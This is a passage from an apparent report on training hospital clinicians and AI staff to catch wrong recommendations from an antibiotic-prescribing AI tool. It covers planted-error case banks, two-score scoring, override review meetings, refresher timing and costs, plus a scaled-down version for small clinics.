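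The teacher asks anyone who halved Mrs Brandt's dose what rule they were following. The rule "weak kidneys need less drug" would have helped with Mr Lund's later doses, but he also needed a full first dose. The learner needs a rule that separates the first dose from later ones. Halving Mrs Brandt's dose could leave a life-threatening infection undertreated, so it counts as an error, just as missing the mistake in Mr Lund's dosing does.

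### The case bank

The programme needs about 100 cases. Clinicians practise on 36, of which 12 contain wrong advice. The test uses another 40, half of them with wrong advice, and refreshers use the remaining 24, eight of them with wrong advice.

| Advice | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right and ordinary | 40 | Standard antibiotic and dose |
| Right but odd | 20 | Mrs Brandt's large first dose |
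| Wrong: old or missing patient data | 10 | Mr Lund's creatinine |
| Wrong: contraindication outside the tool's data | 8 | Severe penicillin allergy mentioned only in a letter |
| Wrong: earlier culture or local resistance ignored | 8 | Resistant microbe found last month at another hospital |
| Wrong: missing step | 8 | Gentamicin with no blood test to check its level |
| Wrong: patient unlike those the tool is for | 6 | Adult dose rule applied to a patient on dialysis |

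Most of the wrong cases should come from the two months before launch, so that they reflect how this tool fails. The rest can draw on reviews of other tools. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, describes systems whose advice matched the guideline but did not account for the patient's contraindications.

Two specialists answer each case separately before it enters the bank. If they disagree about the right treatment, teachers can use the case for discussion but not for scoring.

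#### Why the error rate is higher than on the ward

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a learner has to work through 240 realistic cases to see 12 wrong recommendations, which takes 12 hours at three minutes per case. If one in three is wrong, she sees 12 in under two hours.

The tendency to miss rare targets also appears outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so slowly that only about 1% of all the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in one sitting, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

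A high error rate can also teach people to reject too much. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, participants missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items, and wrongly flagged more than half of the non-targets when targets made up 90%.

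The hospital should therefore never present a test score as the share of errors its doctors catch on the ward. Teachers can tell learners the real error rate and include long runs of correct advice in the refreshers. Evans and colleagues also mention laboratory work in which a burst of frequent targets affected how people later searched for rare ones. Five minutes of practice cases at the start of a shift might therefore help, but nobody seems to have tried this with prescribing.

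### Scoring

Each clinician gets two scores. The first is the share of wrong recommendations that she replaced with a safe order. The second is the share of right recommendations that she kept or replaced with something equally good. The table shows the test scores of three invented clinicians.

| Clinician | Wrong advice caught | Right advice kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Amin | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 85% |
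| Dr Bell | 20 of 20 (100%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 70% |
| Dr Costa | 6 of 20 (30%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 65% |

A test that counted only the errors caught would rank Dr Bell first. But if 5% of recommendations on the ward were wrong and both doctors behaved as they did in the test, then for every 1,000 recommendations Dr Bell would reject 570 of the 950 correct ones and Dr Amin would reject 95.

The assessor records calls for help in a separate column, because a junior doctor who calls the pharmacist has acted safely but has not shown that she could solve the problem alone. The assessor also notes which errors each clinician missed. Anyone who misses a potentially fatal error reviews it with a teacher that week, whatever her total score.

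#### What a short test can show

Dr Amin caught 16 of 20 planted errors. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share she would catch in the long run is roughly 56% to 94%. If she had caught 64 of 80, the interval would still be about 70% to 88%, and the test would have taken four times as long.

A pass mark of 16 would therefore misjudge many people. A clinician who catches 80% of such errors in the long run would fail 37% of the time, while one who catches 70% would pass 24% of the time. The hospital should use individual scores to guide feedback, not to decide who may prescribe.

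The pooled results are more useful. With 120 clinicians, the hospital would have 2,400 responses to wrong advice, enough to show which kinds of error its staff miss most. Those responses still concern only 20 planted errors, so they cannot show how staff would handle kinds of error not in the test.

### Practice without AI and refreshers

For about one new patient in five, the prescriber chooses the antibiotic and dose without the tool, and the ward pharmacist reviews the order as usual. Hunton and colleagues gave this proportion as an example, and nobody knows the right one. When a trainee's choice differs from the tool's, supervisors can use the DEFT-AI questions that Liu and colleagues describe.

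Each update to the tool can make the training outdated. Before a new version goes live, the AI experts run all 100 cases through it and list every recommendation that has changed. Clinicians then spend 30 minutes on a selection of those cases and on any new failures. They also need to know which failures the update has fixed, because a doctor who still expects the tool to use old creatinine results may override it when it is right. The supplier's contract should therefore require notice of every update.

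A tool can also become less accurate even when nobody has changed it. Fosset and colleagues point out that international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis in 2016 and that models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. An antibiotic tool could also deteriorate as local bacteria become resistant. If monitoring shows such a change, the hospital holds a refresher without waiting for the tool to be updated.

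The German experts surveyed by Tokgöz and colleagues strongly agreed that users of antibiotic tools need training and continuing familiarisation. There is no good evidence on how often to hold refreshers.

### Training the AI experts

Each AI expert spends two eight-hour shifts on the wards, one with a pharmacist and one in the evening with a junior doctor. The expert follows ten antibiotic orders from the first measurement until a nurse gives the drug, and notes where each number came from, how old it was and who interrupted the prescriber.

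Six one-hour error reviews follow. A pharmacist brings real prescribing errors, including some that did not involve AI, and the AI experts trace how each one happened. They then say whether their tool would have prevented the error, repeated it or made it harder to see.

To pass, each expert examines a set of 200 anonymised antibiotic orders that contains ten planted faults. For example:

- Creatinine appears in different units. A normal result of 1.0 mg per decilitre is about 88 in micromoles per litre, so mixing them up can turn healthy kidneys into failing ones.
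- Someone has filled in missing weights with the hospital average.
- The allergy field reads "none" for patients whose allergies nobody asked about.
- The file marks a wrong dose as correct because a doctor signed it.

The set also contains unusual but correct data that an expert might wrongly delete as a mistake, such as the record of a patient who lost 9 kg in a week because doctors drained excess fluid.

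For each fault, the expert explains how it could harm someone, proposes a fix and estimates how much work the fix would create for ward staff. A doctor and a pharmacist mark the answers. To pass, the expert must find every fault that could kill and at least seven of the ten overall. An expert who fails reviews the missed faults with the pharmacist and tries a new set. Ten faults are too few to rank experts, but one who misses a potentially fatal fault needs more training before changing the tool.

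### Joint override reviews

Every two weeks, clinicians and AI experts spend 45 minutes reviewing overrides. The group has seven members: an infection doctor, a pharmacist, a nurse, two AI experts, the programme lead and a prescriber whose override is under review.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Mayo Clinic. A five-person team of clinical and technical staff met every two weeks to study overridden alerts and took its findings to a panel of more than 30 experts. Of about 1,500 alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode one of these, a reminder to verify a patient's medicines, 99% of the time. It appeared when a doctor opened the medicines list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

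In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for another alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions. The technical staff found no fault in its logic and no recent change to it. Clinical staff and managers said in interviews that the organisation had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Neither the technical staff nor those interviewed would have been likely to explain the rise alone.

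If the antibiotic tool makes 400 recommendations a week and prescribers override 10%, the group will have 80 overrides to consider at each meeting. The pharmacist sorts them beforehand and picks about eight to discuss, including any that suggest serious danger. She also checks 20 recommendations that prescribers accepted.

*Why do users override alerts?* describes using an LLM to summarise clinicians' override comments, which could save the pharmacist time. But a summary can't be better than the comments it is based on, and the Saudi records suggest that many of the comments will be useless.

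Mr Lund's case shows how an override could lead to a fix. An AI expert suggests that the tool should not recommend any dose if the creatinine result is more than two days old. The nurse objects that most patients arrive at night, when results take hours, so the tool would give no recommendation when doctors most need one. They agree that it should recommend the first dose straight away and calculate the interval once a new result arrives. The old version of the case stays in the bank so that the experts can test whether the fix works.

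Sometimes the clinician was wrong. If several prescribers have halved a vancomycin dose like Mrs Brandt's, the group adds a similar case to the next refresher, and the developers add the words "first dose only" to the screen. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* recommends that teachers and residents keep a structured log of their reasons when AI and expert opinion differ. The group could keep a similar log of each decision, who will act on it and by when. The group leaves out prescribers' names because people who fear blame will stop reporting.

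The AI experts should not simply retrain the tool on doctors' final orders, because some overrides are mistakes. Fosset and colleagues describe a related danger in retraining on patient outcomes. If a sepsis tool prompts early treatment and high-risk patients then survive, a model retrained on those outcomes may learn that such patients were never at high risk.

### Teachers, protected time and cost

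A pharmacist and a doctor, both with expertise in infections, teach each practice session. They take the test themselves first, which also helps identify badly written cases. The programme lead has half a day a week for this work, the lower end of the range Kelly and colleagues propose for a clinician leading AI teaching in a medical school.

The hospital has to free clinicians from other duties to attend training. At the Mayo Clinic, managers blocked out time in clinicians' calendars for the chemotherapy sessions, and eight of the ten invited took part. In one of the English prescribing studies, five of 12 junior doctors could not attend because of clinical commitments. They later made errors in 41% of the items they prescribed, compared with 16% for those who attended. Some of that gap may exist because the busiest doctors both missed the training and made more mistakes, which is a further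 reason to protect their time.

The table estimates the first year's work.

| Item | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' time | 120 people × 7.25 hours | 870 |
| AI experts' time | 4 people × 25 hours | 100 |
| Writing and checking cases | 100 cases × 2.5 hours | 250 |
| Teaching and personal feedback | 20 groups × 3 sessions × 2 teachers, plus 120 half-hours | 180 |
| Joint reviews, with preparation | 26 meetings × 7.25 hours | about 190 |
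| Programme lead | 46 weeks × 4 hours | 184 |
| **Total** | | **about 1,770** |

At an assumed average of $100 an hour, the programme would cost about $177,000, or just under $1,500 per prescriber. If a serious antibiotic error costs the hospital $10,000, the programme would have to prevent about 18 such errors a year to pay for itself. Green and colleagues calculated that their training cost less than the errors they observed, but that result comes from the same small, non-randomised groups.

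The software need not add much to the cost. Wyatt and colleagues used their record system's practice environment, which reset the invented patients every night, and described the cost as low. If money is short, the hospital could test 30 randomly chosen clinicians instead of all 120, which would save 180 hours and still show which errors staff tend to miss. Cutting the feedback instead would save less and might do more harm.

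### A smaller version for a clinic

A clinic with three doctors and two nurses cannot write 100 cases or hold fortnightly reviews, but it could begin with a 30-minute workshop in place of an existing meeting, as Stephenson and colleagues did with residents at the Mayo Clinic. After the introduction, they spent ten minutes on a case, eight on their method for checking answers and two on matching the amount of checking to the risk. The clinic could use Mr Lund's case in the workshop and then discuss one new case for ten minutes each month.

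The cases would come from a shared regional bank. Kelly and colleagues suggest that medical schools share online practice environments because they are expensive to build, and the same reasoning applies to small clinics. The clinic also needs a phone number for a hospital pharmacist, a one-page sheet on the tool, and a named person who reports overrides to the supplier and the regional group each month. With five staff, test scores would show little, so the clinic should discuss the errors instead of giving the test.

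Staff at small clinics can learn to use a new tool quickly. KIOS's *Can a digital tablet cut back a country's overuse of antibiotics?* (2026) reports on 32 clinics in Rwanda that introduced a tablet program to guide staff through diagnosis and treatment. According to one of the researchers, a day of practice was enough to learn it. The share of children's visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription fell from 71% to 25%, and the children did not become sicker.

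The program follows fixed guidelines and does not learn from data. It also came with simple tests, such as blood oxygen measurement, so the result cannot be credited to the training alone. The result shows that staff followed good advice, but not whether they would have rejected bad advice. Each consultation with the tablet takes about ten minutes, and nurses there can see 60 patients a day. A nurse who used it for every patient would need ten hours, before spending any time checking its advice.
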